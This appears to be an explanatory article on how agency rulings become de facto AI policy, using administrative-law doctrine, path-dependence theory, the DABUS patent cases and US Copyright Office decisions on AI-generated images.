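# How administrative agencies set de facto AI policy through individual rulings

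## How a decision about one applicant becomes a rule for everyone

Administrative agencies are government bodies that each carry out a particular set of laws, such as patent offices, data protection authorities, drug regulators and export licensing bureaus. Much of their daily work is issuing individual rulings, which are official decisions addressed to one party, such as a refusal, an approval, a settlement order or a licence letter. Occasionally, people who had no part in a case begin to follow the ruling too. The ruling then becomes de facto policy, a rule followed in practice although no legislature or formal rulemaking adopted it.

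Agencies have made many such rulings about AI. Patent examiners had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor because an applicant named one on the form. Copyright officials had to decide who, if anyone, is the author of a picture made with AI. In June 2026 an export-control letter to a single company, Anthropic, took two of its AI models offline. Most of the officials in these cases worked from laws written without AI in mind, and they could not wait for new laws because they had to answer the applications.

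### Rules, orders and guidance

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it. In the United States, Congress creates each agency by a statute that assigns its task and limits its authority. The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 sets the procedure that nearly all federal agencies share. It defines a "rule" as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and rulemaking as the process of writing, amending or repealing one. Usually the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final text. An "order" is the agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, and adjudication is the process of reaching one.

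The Act's definition of adjudication includes licensing, and a "license" can be any permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission. An official who registers a copyright or clears a medical device is therefore adjudicating, even without a hearing.

Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads the law. American agencies may issue it without first asking for public comments. It does not formally bind the public, but agency staff follow it.

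*A Change of Policy* (Todd Phillips, 2021) uses an old classroom example to show how much individual rulings and regulations overlap. An agency that enforces a ban on vehicles in the park can rule on whether one particular object is a vehicle. In the same order, it can list the factors it will apply to every later object. It could have put the same list in a regulation, but the procedure would have been different, and so would the set of people who had a chance to object.

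American agencies began by deciding individual cases and turned to rulemaking in the 1960s. Phillips wants them to return to adjudication because rulemaking then became slower. Courts began to expect an answer to every serious comment, presidents required cost-benefit studies and White House approval, and Congress required further analyses. These requirements could add months or years to the process. Some agencies never switched to rulemaking. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, noted that the National Labor Relations Board still made its policy almost entirely through cases, though Congress had given it the power to issue rules more than half a century earlier.

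### The permission to make policy case by case

The legal basis for this practice comes from a dispute over utility shares. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering reorganisation plans from Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company, sixteen of the company's officers and directors bought about 7.5% of its preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The buyers concealed nothing, and no statute or regulation forbade the purchases. The SEC nevertheless refused to let them convert the shares and made them surrender the stock at cost plus interest.

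In 1943 the Supreme Court set that order aside because the SEC had relied on judge-made principles of fairness that did not support it, and a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency itself gave. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on the Holding Company Act and its own experience with reorganisations. The managers objected that the SEC could at most write a general rule for the future. The Court rejected that argument in 1947, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* Justice Murphy wrote that agencies should fill gaps in a statute by rule as far as possible, but that the choice between a rule and an individual order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

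Murphy gave three situations in which an agency needs the freedom to decide case by case: it could not have foreseen the problem, it has too little experience to commit itself to a hard rule, or the problem varies too much for any general rule to capture. Officials who meet a new kind of AI system can usually cite at least one of them. Murphy observed that every case of first impression applies a new standard to past conduct, whether in court or in an agency. A reviewing court has to weigh the unfairness of doing so against the harm of a result that defeats the statute.

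Justice Jackson's dissent is still the best criticism of this approach. He wrote that the majority had deferred to the SEC's experience "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". Other investors who had bought the same shares at the same time and price could convert theirs. Worse, the SEC had expressly declined to set a general rule, so nobody could tell what it would do next time. Justice Frankfurter, who joined the dissent, had made the same complaint in a private letter to a colleague. The SEC, Frankfurter (1946) wrote, had decided the case without reference to anything that would govern the same case if it came up again tomorrow. People now make this complaint in the argument over whether to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, by individual letter.

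Only four justices supported the *Chenery* opinion. Two took no part, two dissented and one agreed only with the result. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into the case, and that lawmaking through adjudication is constitutionally doubtful enough to deserve a presumption against it. But the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974), which concerned 25 purchasing staff at an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York, who wanted to unionise. An appeals court had told the Board that, after a long line of decisions treating such buyers as managers, it could change its mind only through rulemaking. The justices ruled that the Board could announce new principles in a case, and that it had good reason to do so here because buyers' duties differ so much between companies that a general standard would be of little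 use.

Under *Bell Aerospace*, a court may still find that an agency abused its discretion by choosing adjudication. The justices noted that the Board was not imposing new liability for conduct in good-faith reliance on its earlier statements, and that no fines or damages were at stake. A company that has built a product around an agency's earlier position would have a stronger argument than Bell Aerospace did.

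### What judges now decide for themselves

*Chenery* settled which procedure an agency may use. A separate standard governs how closely courts check an agency's reading of the law, and that standard changed in 2024. For forty years, judges had followed *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution. If the statute was clear, the court applied it. If it was silent or ambiguous on the question, the court accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

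The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which arose from a fisheries regulation, overruled *Chevron*. Courts must now decide for themselves the best reading of a statute, and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous. They may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has held it consistently since. Courts still review agencies' fact-finding and policy choices deferentially. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress left something to the agency's discretion, for instance by using a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable", the court checks only that the agency stayed within bounds and reasoned its way to the result.

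Courts therefore defer to some individual rulings much more than others. Whether the word "inventor" in a patent statute can cover a machine is a question of law, so an agency's answer carries weight only if its reasoning persuades the court. Whether the test data for a medical device are good enough is largely a question of fact and expert judgment, and courts still tend to defer to the agency on such questions.

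*Loper Bright* made an agency's early interpretation of a statute easier to challenge in court. But once a court has agreed with the interpretation, it becomes harder for later officials to drop, because it then rests on judicial precedent. Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its interpretation and claim deference for the new one too. *Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*.

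The ruling that ended Chevron deference did not speed up Congress. *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, an opinion piece by Georgetown University researchers Murdick and Daniels, advised agencies to use their existing authority over AI instead of pursuing new regulations. In practice, that means more guidance and more individual rulings.

### How a ruling travels

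An order binds the party it names, but it also affects other people in several ways, most obviously as formal precedent. In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board announced, in a case about Excelsior Underwear, that employers must supply a list of their employees before a union election. It then enforced the requirement against other employers. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld one of those later orders, and four justices remarked that decided cases generally serve as a guide to what an agency will do in future ones. Court judgments have a wider effect because lower courts must follow them.

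Most applicants encounter a precedent only through an examiner who follows a manual. American patent examiners use the *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure*, and copyright registration staff use the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*. Once an office adds the outcome of one dispute to its manual, examiners routinely apply it to thousands of later applicants. An applicant who thinks the manual is wrong has to pay for an appeal, and changing the application is often cheaper.

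Private parties also adjust without being told to. Lawyers base their advice on the latest ruling, companies write it into contracts, and engineers design products to fit it. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that precedent lets people predict the consequences of what they do, but also makes it harder for judges to adjust to new conditions and may even make them less likely to notice that conditions have changed.

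Authorities elsewhere may copy the ruling. A regulator in one country does not have to follow a regulator in another, but copying a reasoned decision saves work, and a company that operates in both countries would rather have the same answer in both. Similarly, the economic history entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

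Finally, legislators may adopt the ruling, sometimes by doing nothing, as the other half of *Bell Aerospace* shows. During the 1940s the Board decided, one company at a time, that "managerial" employees did not belong in bargaining units with ordinary workers. Congress amended the labour statute in 1947 and again in 1959 without changing this. When the Board tried to narrow the exclusion in 1970, the Supreme Court held that Congress had accepted the old reading and the agency was no longer free to abandon it. The dissenting justices thought that the Board had squarely held managers to be outside the Act only twice. If they were right, a handful of rulings became law largely because Congress left them in place.

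Legislators can also override a ruling. In 1945 the National Labor Relations Board decided that foremen could form unions. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947, and later that year Congress excluded supervisors from the National Labor Relations Act.

### Path dependence

These channels matter because they can make an early decision hard to undo. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on which decision came first because early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. The idea comes from economics, where Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) illustrates it with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first drivers use both sides. Once one side happens to get ahead, joining the majority becomes safer, and soon everyone drives there. Nobody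 could have predicted which side would win, and the winner need not be the better one.

Arthur's formal model has two groups of buyers who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each group has a natural favourite, but every purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers. In an example with invented numbers, one group values technology B at 5 points more than A, and each earlier purchase adds one point to a technology's value. Once A leads by six purchases, that group buys A too, and from then on everybody does. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), stresses that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse this.

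The economist Paul David had made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of a small early advantage that lasted. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He complained that many writers use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters. He reserved the term for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He thought politics was especially prone to this, partly because its formal institutions are designed to resist change.

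Pierson's illustration is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. Late draws have much less effect. With 50 balls of each colour, one more red moves the chance from 50% to about 50.5%. Over a very long run, the colour drawn first ends up in the majority three times out of four.

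If you repeat the exercise without adding anything, the chance of red is 1/2 on every draw, and the first ball has no influence on the thousandth.

| Starting with one red and one black ball | Each draw adds a ball of its colour | The drawn ball goes back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of red after a first red | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the first five draws all match | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Chance of 40 to 60 reds in 100 draws | about 21% | about 96% |

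An agency's ruling on one applicant makes the same outcome more likely in later cases when it leads to an entry in a manual, a clause in a contract, or a similar decision by a foreign office. If it has no such effect, the odds in the next case don't change.

The urn is a simplification. Scott Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the order of the draws doesn't affect the urn's final contents, so red, red, black leaves the same urn as black, red, red. In law the order often does matter, since a court that has adopted one answer may never give the alternative a fair hearing. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Oona Hathaway calls this sequencing path dependence and traces it to rational choice theory. She distinguishes it from the increasing-returns kind that Arthur and Pierson describe and from an evolutionary kind with roots in biology. Page adds that precedent favours early decisions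 without making them permanent, because courts can and do overturn them.

### Three questions for any early ruling

Every subject has a first ruling, so being first is not by itself evidence of path dependence. Three questions help to tell whether a ruling on AI shaped later ones.

A ruling is more likely to have become a general rule if it survived a change of officials or a court challenge. If new leadership dropped it within months, the ruling was easy to reverse and had not set lasting policy. Survival is weaker evidence when nobody with the money and legal standing to challenge the ruling ever tried.

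If independent decision-makers elsewhere reached the same answer, the wording of the statutes probably settled the matter, and the first ruling just happened to come first. Page makes a similar point about the American West. The California gold strike influenced where settlers went in a given year, but people would have moved there eventually without it. Copying looks just like independent agreement from the outside, so it matters whether later decision-makers cited the earlier ones and whether they gave their own reasons.

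How hard a ruling is to reverse depends partly on who has come to rely on it. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, the comparative lawyer John Bell ties the scope for legal change to how many other parts of the law depend on a rule. Contracts, products and investments that depend on a ruling also make it harder to reverse. The encyclopedia entry on path dependence that FindLaw hosts applies the term "lock-in" only where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. By that strict standard, a ruling is not locked in if it lasted because it was sensible or because replacing it would have cost more than it was worth.

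## Patent offices and the AI named as inventor

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how the invention works. Most patent offices require an application to name the inventor, because the right to the patent starts with that person. A company can own a patent, but it must get the right from the inventor, usually one of its employees.

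In October and November 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, applied to the British and European patent offices for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He named no inventor. When the offices asked for a name, he answered that his AI system, DABUS, had made both inventions by itself and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS.

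DABUS is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". As Justice Beach described it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), it consists of many neural networks that each represent one concept, such as money. Random disturbances join the networks into new chains of concepts, and the system strengthens some chains and weakens others. Thaler called its output autonomous, but Justice Beach, who ruled in his favour, considered the system only semi-autonomous.

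Thaler and his collaborators, including the law professor Ryan Abbott, filed parallel applications around the world as test cases. The result resembles a natural experiment, because the applicant, the machine and the inventions were the same everywhere and only the statutes and officials differed. Officials also generally took Thaler's account of the facts as given. In Britain, nobody investigated whether DABUS had really produced the two inventions, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The comparison is imperfect because later officials could read the earlier decisions.

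### Why the offices refused

The British patent office issued the first written decision. After a telephone hearing in November 2019, the hearing officer, Huw Jones, ruled that DABUS was not a person and so could not be an inventor. He also found that DABUS could not own anything, so it had no right to pass on to Thaler, and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to a patent. The European Patent Office issued its refusals in January 2020, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) turned down his American applications later that year.

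All three offices rejected Thaler's applications on formal grounds. The European Patent Office checks the inventor's name before it examines whether an invention deserves a patent, according to one of its press summaries. The officials therefore did not have to decide whether the container was new or whether DABUS had designed it.

In the United States, Thaler submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself. The USPTO told him his applications lacked a valid inventor because "a machine does not qualify as an inventor". He sued, and a federal district court sided with the office.

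In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, ruled that an AI cannot be an inventor, based on the word "individual" in the Patent Act. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Federal Circuit found no such indication. The Act also requires each inventor to swear to a belief about "himself or herself", without adding "itself".

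Thaler argued that another section of the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that Congress uses "whoever" for companies as well as people. The judges answered that a patent must still meet the Act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor. Their court had said in 1993 and 2013, in cases about corporations and sovereign states, that only natural persons can be inventors. The judges reviewed the USPTO's reading afresh and found the statute unambiguous, so their ruling did not rely on *Chevron* deference and was unaffected when *Chevron* was overruled in 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*.

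The European Patent Convention gives the right to a patent to the inventor or the inventor's "successor in title", meaning someone who has taken over that right. Thaler lost both of his European appeals on 21 December 2021, in the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) for the container and in the almost identical *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021) for the beacon. The Legal Board of Appeal first cited the dictionary definition of an inventor as a person. It added that the rules on naming inventors exist mainly to protect the inventor's rights, and that a machine has none.

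As a fallback, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The Board accepted that the duty to name an inventor may not apply if no human made the invention. But it held that applicants who are not the inventor must still explain how they acquired the right to the patent, and that owning a machine does not make anyone its successor in title.

The Board also agreed with Thaler that the convention arguably allows patents on inventions that no human made. An AI-made invention could then qualify for a patent that nobody has the right to hold. The Board thought lawmakers should decide whether to close this gap. It doubted that the gap caused much trouble, since it knew of no unrelated application that raised the issue and no case law that would stop a machine's user or owner from naming himself as inventor. Thaler's campaign, the Artificial Inventor Project,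 presented the decision as offering a "path forward".

British judges reached the same result under the Patents Act 1977, which defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The Act lists who may receive a patent and ends the list with "and to no other person". Lord Kitchin, writing for all five justices of the UK Supreme Court in December 2023, held that the list does not include someone whose only claim is that he owns the machine. He stressed that the case was narrow and that the court did not have to decide the policy question of whether the law should protect machine-made inventions. Thaler had also never argued that he himself was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. If he had, Lord Kitchin wrote, the outcome "might well have been different".

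### The case for an AI inventor

Thaler came closest to winning in Australia, where the Patents Act does not define "inventor". The Deputy Commissioner of Patents treated his application as lapsed in February 2021, but Justice Beach overturned that decision in July. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and can describe a person or a thing, as "computer" has.

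Justice Beach thought the patent office had confused who can own a patent with who can invent. Only a legal person can own a patent, but that does not mean only a person can invent. Under the office's reading, an invention that met every other requirement would go unprotected because it had no human inventor, which he considered the opposite of the Act's purpose. He suggested that Thaler could own what DABUS produced in the way that a farmer owns the young of his animals.

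Thaler also made a practical argument to the European Patent Office: refusing to record an AI as inventor would push applicants to name a human who had not done the work, making the public record false. He also argued that patents on AI-made inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish what the machines produce. The Australian Commissioner replied that a reward cannot encourage a machine. That is true but does not answer Thaler's argument, because a reward can encourage the machine's owner.

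The incentive argument is good, but it supports less than Thaler asked for. An owner has the same reason to invest whether the form names the machine, a human user or nobody, as long as somebody can get the patent. Lord Justice Birss, a British appeal judge, would have allowed roughly that. He agreed that DABUS was not an inventor but would have let the applications proceed, because Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was and the office had no duty to check whether his claim was sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning before the Supreme Court, which rejected it.

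In April 2022, five judges of the Full Federal Court of Australia reversed Justice Beach in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. They held that under the Australian Act every route to a patent begins with "a person who is the inventor", and that anyone else must receive the right from that person, for example by assignment or inheritance. They traced this idea to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, under which the Crown rewarded human ingenuity. They also thought Justice Beach had decided which policy was desirable and then read it into the statute. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November.

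The Federal Court of Australia judges thought the underlying problem needed attention "with some urgency". A legislature that wanted to recognise AI inventors would have to choose whether the patent goes to the machine's owner, the software's developer, the person who supplied the data, or someone else. It might also have to raise the standard of inventiveness, since patent law measures an invention against what a skilled but unimaginative human would find obvious. The judges disputed Justice Beach's claim that AI-made inventions would go unprotected. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, so no court had considered whether he might legally be one.

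South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive, so many commentators discount the grant. But the other offices refused Thaler before reaching that examination, so the more important difference is that the South African office published no reasoning that others could adopt. The Federal Circuit dismissed the grant, noting that South Africa's officials were not interpreting the American statute. By 2025 South Africa's was still the only patent office to have recognised DABUS, according to *Who can be an inventor?*, an analysis from the Swiss university USI.

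### Naming the person behind the machine

In Germany, Thaler asked to name DABUS as the inventor, to name nobody, or to name himself while stating in the patent's description that an AI had created the invention. The Federal Court of Justice rejected all three options in *DABUS* (2024), but accepted a form on which Thaler named himself as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The president of the German patent office had objected to that wording, but the judges considered the words about prompting DABUS legally irrelevant.

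Under Germany's generous standard, a person qualifies as an inventor by making a contribution that significantly influenced the overall result, even if the AI did most of the work. The judges left open which contributions are enough. Programming the system, choosing its training data, starting the search or picking among the results might qualify, and the judges did not rule out that owning the system could too.

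They were confident that applicants could always find some human contribution because, according to literature from 2019 to 2023, no existing system searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. That premise gets weaker as people give AI systems broader goals and less direction, unless building or owning the system is enough to make someone an inventor.

Switzerland took a similar path in June 2025, when its Federal Administrative Court upheld the refusal to register DABUS as an inventor, according to the court's media release *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). The judges added that a person who contributes to the AI's process and recognises that it has produced an invention can be the inventor. The application could therefore continue with Thaler named as the inventor.

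Japan's patent office ordered Thaler to name a natural person as inventor and dismissed his application when he refused, according to The Legal 500's *AI Update*. He had argued that an invention made without human help does not need a named inventor. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) ruled against him that January and left the treatment of AI inventions to legislators. On 4 March 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese organisation that follows software law.

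### How much must a human contribute?

These rulings settled little for the far larger number of applicants who use AI and name themselves as inventors. The Federal Circuit had expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI's help. In February 2024 the USPTO tried to answer that question with guidance.

The USPTO borrowed a test that courts use to decide which members of a team count as joint inventors, from the 1998 case *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* Each person must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which usually means making it and showing that it works. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors. The USPTO applied these factors to people who worked with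 an AI, almost as if the AI were a colleague. At least one human had to contribute significantly to each of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) rescinded all of the earlier guidance. The agency reasoned that the *Pannu* factors determine whether several people are joint inventors, and that an AI is not a person, so someone who works alone with an AI has no possible joint inventor. The agency compared AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, and returned to the ordinary question of whether the person conceived the invention.

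Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea has to be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a particular enzyme, and an AI model proposes 200 molecules. If no other person is involved, the two tests would probably work like this:

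| What the chemist does | *Pannu* factors (February 2024) | Conception (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the enzyme to the model and claims its top suggestion unchanged | Probably fails, because the chemist posed a problem and added nothing significant to the answer | Unclear, because the chemist started with only a goal but now has one exact molecule in mind |
| Makes and tests the molecules, then claims the one that works | May pass, because a successful experiment can be a significant contribution | Stronger, but the idea for the molecule still came from the model |
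| Redesigns a suggested molecule so that the body absorbs it, then claims the new version | Passes | Passes, because the chemist worked out the specific molecule in the claim |

The doubtful cases depend on what it means to conceive something. A chemist who reads a structure off a screen has a complete and exact idea of the molecule, but it is debatable whether the chemist's mind formed that idea or only received it. The USPTO seems to favour the lenient view. It wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools, and it cited case law that lets inventors use other people's ideas. But it also wrote that the human must have conceived the claimed invention.

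A court that applied the conception test strictly could leave the chemist worse off than in 2024. A significant contribution was enough under the *Pannu* factors, but the conception test requires a lone inventor to have had the whole invention in mind, since no human colleague supplied the rest.

If a biologist joins the project, the *Pannu* factors still apply to the two humans, so a biologist who only explained textbook facts about the enzyme would not be a joint inventor.

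Neither test would stop many applications at the patent office. The USPTO presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors, and it instructs examiners to reject claims when the form lists an AI as an inventor. The chemist would run into trouble years later, if a competitor accused of copying the drug argued in court that the chemist had not invented it. The judges would not have to follow either version of the guidance.

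### Why the refusal outlasted the test

The rule that an AI cannot be an inventor has survived challenges in the highest courts of Britain, Germany and Japan, and the highest courts of the United States and Australia declined to reconsider it. Thaler has also exhausted his appeals in a parallel American copyright case (Holland & Knight, 2026). After the change of government in the United States, the USPTO (2025) dropped the *Pannu* approach but kept the ban on AI inventors. Its announcement cited a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review the previous administration's policies.

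The *Pannu* approach lasted 21 months. No statute required it and the Federal Circuit had not endorsed it, so new leadership could withdraw it with a two-page notice.

The evidence suggests that patent offices refused AI inventors almost unanimously mostly because of their statutes, not because later offices copied the first refusals. The German judges listed matching decisions from Britain, Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the European Patent Office, then gave their own reasons from German law. Lord Kitchin wrote that Thaler's lack of success elsewhere did not help the British office, because the answer depended on the British Act. The rule that an inventor must be a natural person also predates DABUS. It appears in the American cases from 1993 and 2013, and Britain's highest court described the inventor as a natural person in 2007, in a dispute unrelated to AI.

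Justice Beach's ruling is the best test of whether a different early decision would have changed later ones. He ruled for Thaler in a long, reasoned judgment in July 2021, before the European Patent Office Board, the Federal Circuit or the UK Supreme Court had ruled. None of them followed it. The European Board considered his judgment but put it aside because Australia does not belong to the European Patent Convention. If his ruling had so little influence, an early ruling for Thaler by the British hearing officer would probably not have changed much either.

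The agreement among these countries is weaker evidence than their number suggests. British and Australian patent law both descend from the 1624 statute, and Parliament wrote much of the 1977 Act to match the European convention. Legislators in all these places also assumed inventors were human, so the courts enforced an assumption that nobody had examined with AI in mind.

The rule has probably lasted partly because most applicants can comply by naming a person, and few have a reason to spend years in court as Thaler did. It disadvantages anyone who sincerely believes that no human made the invention, and it may keep the public from ever learning how much the machine did.

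The American rule also affects filings in other countries. An inventor who files abroad first can usually ask the USPTO to use the foreign filing date, which matters when rivals are working on the same idea. The USPTO refuses if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor, as Thaler's South African application did. Applicants who also want a US patent therefore have a reason to name a human from the start.

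## The US Copyright Office and images made with AI

Under American law, a person who draws a picture or writes a story immediately gets the exclusive right to copy and sell it. Unlike a patent, this copyright does not have to be granted by an office. The US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, keeps a register of copyrights, but registration is voluntary.

A refusal still deprives the applicant of legal advantages. The main benefit of a certificate, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), is that courts presume the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true, so anyone accused of copying has to prove otherwise. Americans must also apply for registration before they can sue. Only those who registered in time can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and can reach $150,000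 per work for deliberate copying. An artist whom the Office has refused may still sue, but cannot claim those damages, and the defendant can show the judge the refusal letter.

The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mostly on what applicants write. It usually cannot tell from a picture how somebody made it.

### Two rulings and a policy

In November 2018, around the time he filed the first DABUS patent applications, Stephen Thaler also applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which shows train tracks leading into a portal framed by green and purple plants (PetaPixel, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case*, 2026). He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and wrote that it had created the picture autonomously. He claimed the copyright as the machine's owner, on the theory that the picture was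 a "work made for hire", the term in American law for a work whose copyright belongs to an employer from the start.

The Office refused to register Stephen Thaler's AI-generated picture in 2019, and made the refusal final in February 2022, because the picture lacked human authorship. Under the human authorship requirement, copyright protects only expression created by a human being. The Office's *Compendium* already told registration staff to reject works that a machine produces "without any creative input or intervention from a human author", a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In 1965 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, wrote that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether the computer had merely assisted a person or had itself conceived and executed the work.

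Thaler's case was easy for the Office because he said no human had contributed, but Kristina Kashtanova's was harder. Kashtanova had registered a comic book, "Zarya of the Dawn", without mentioning that its pictures came from Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions, called prompts. When the Office found out, it began to cancel the registration. Kashtanova replied that the pictures came from trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

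In February 2023 the Office replaced the certificate with a narrower one that covered the text Kashtanova had written and the selection and arrangement of the pictures and text on each page, but not the pictures themselves. In the Office's view, reprinting the book's pages infringes Kashtanova's copyright, but copying a single unedited picture does not.

About three weeks later, on 16 March 2023, the Office published general guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material. The guidance described the refusal of Thaler's application and the comic book decision, and applied their reasoning to all applicants. When an AI produces an image or text in response to a prompt alone, the Office treats the machine as having made it. The Office's reason, quoted by the law firm Bilzin Sumberg, is that users do not exercise "ultimate creative control" over how such systems interpret prompts.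 The Office compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the software decides the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

A person can still claim copyright in their own contributions, such as a creative arrangement of AI-generated pieces or substantial changes to them. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. The guidance took effect immediately, without a draft for public comment, and the Office asked for the public's views five months later.

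### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The best-known refusal under this policy concerned "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture that had won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen applied to register it in September 2022, naming himself as its only author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney, and an examiner asked for his prompts.

Allen would not disclose his prompts, comparing it to explaining a magic trick, but he said they covered the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and era. He had entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four images each time, so he had roughly 2,500 or more to choose from. After settling on one, he altered it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

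The examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work of his own and offered to consider registering that part if he excluded the Midjourney image, which would have taken only a few words on the form. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office refused to register it and upheld that refusal twice when he asked it to reconsider, the last time in September 2023. Allen had applied six months before the guidance existed, but by then his application had become a test of it.

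Cases like Allen's and Kashtanova's came to light only because the works were famous or the artists talked about their methods. An applicant who does not disclose using AI would probably get a full certificate, but a court can later invalidate the registration if the owner knowingly failed to disclose material that somebody else created.

### The 2025 report and its view of prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) set out the Office's position after it received more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which dealt with copyright in AI output. The vast majority of commenters thought that existing law was adequate and that copyright should not cover material made wholly by AI. They disagreed about how much a human has to contribute to a work made partly by AI for copyright to apply.

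The Office answered that this depends on the facts of each case, but concluded that prompts alone do not give the user enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

The Copyright Office reasons mainly that copyright protects the particular way somebody expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In one example from its file on Allen, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green glaze) produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. The user supplied the idea of the pitcher, and the software supplied almost everything a viewer sees. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that the program would fill in at random whatever they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture with a cake.

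The Office does not treat repeated prompting as authorship. It compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, which produces more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. In Allen's case it saw no sign that his first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each step he could only accept the whole picture or try again. Effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright either. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that hard work entitled a telephone company to copyright in an alphabetical list of names and numbers.

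The Office also relied on cases about people who hire others. A manager who told programmers what her company's software should do was not its author, and a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a house was not the author of the drawings. The Office thought Allen had done much the same by giving directions and approving the result.

The report left artists several other ways to get protection. If they feed their own drawing or photograph into an AI system, they keep copyright in whatever parts of it remain perceptible in the output. They can also claim copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material or in creative changes to it. The Office wrote that tools for regenerating chosen areas of a picture can let a user control where individual elements go.

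Kent Keirsey, who runs the image software company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by having an AI regenerate selected areas of the picture about 35 times until the parts fitted together. The Copyright Office first refused to register it, then accepted the application after Keirsey showed how he had chosen and placed the parts. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, not the parts themselves.

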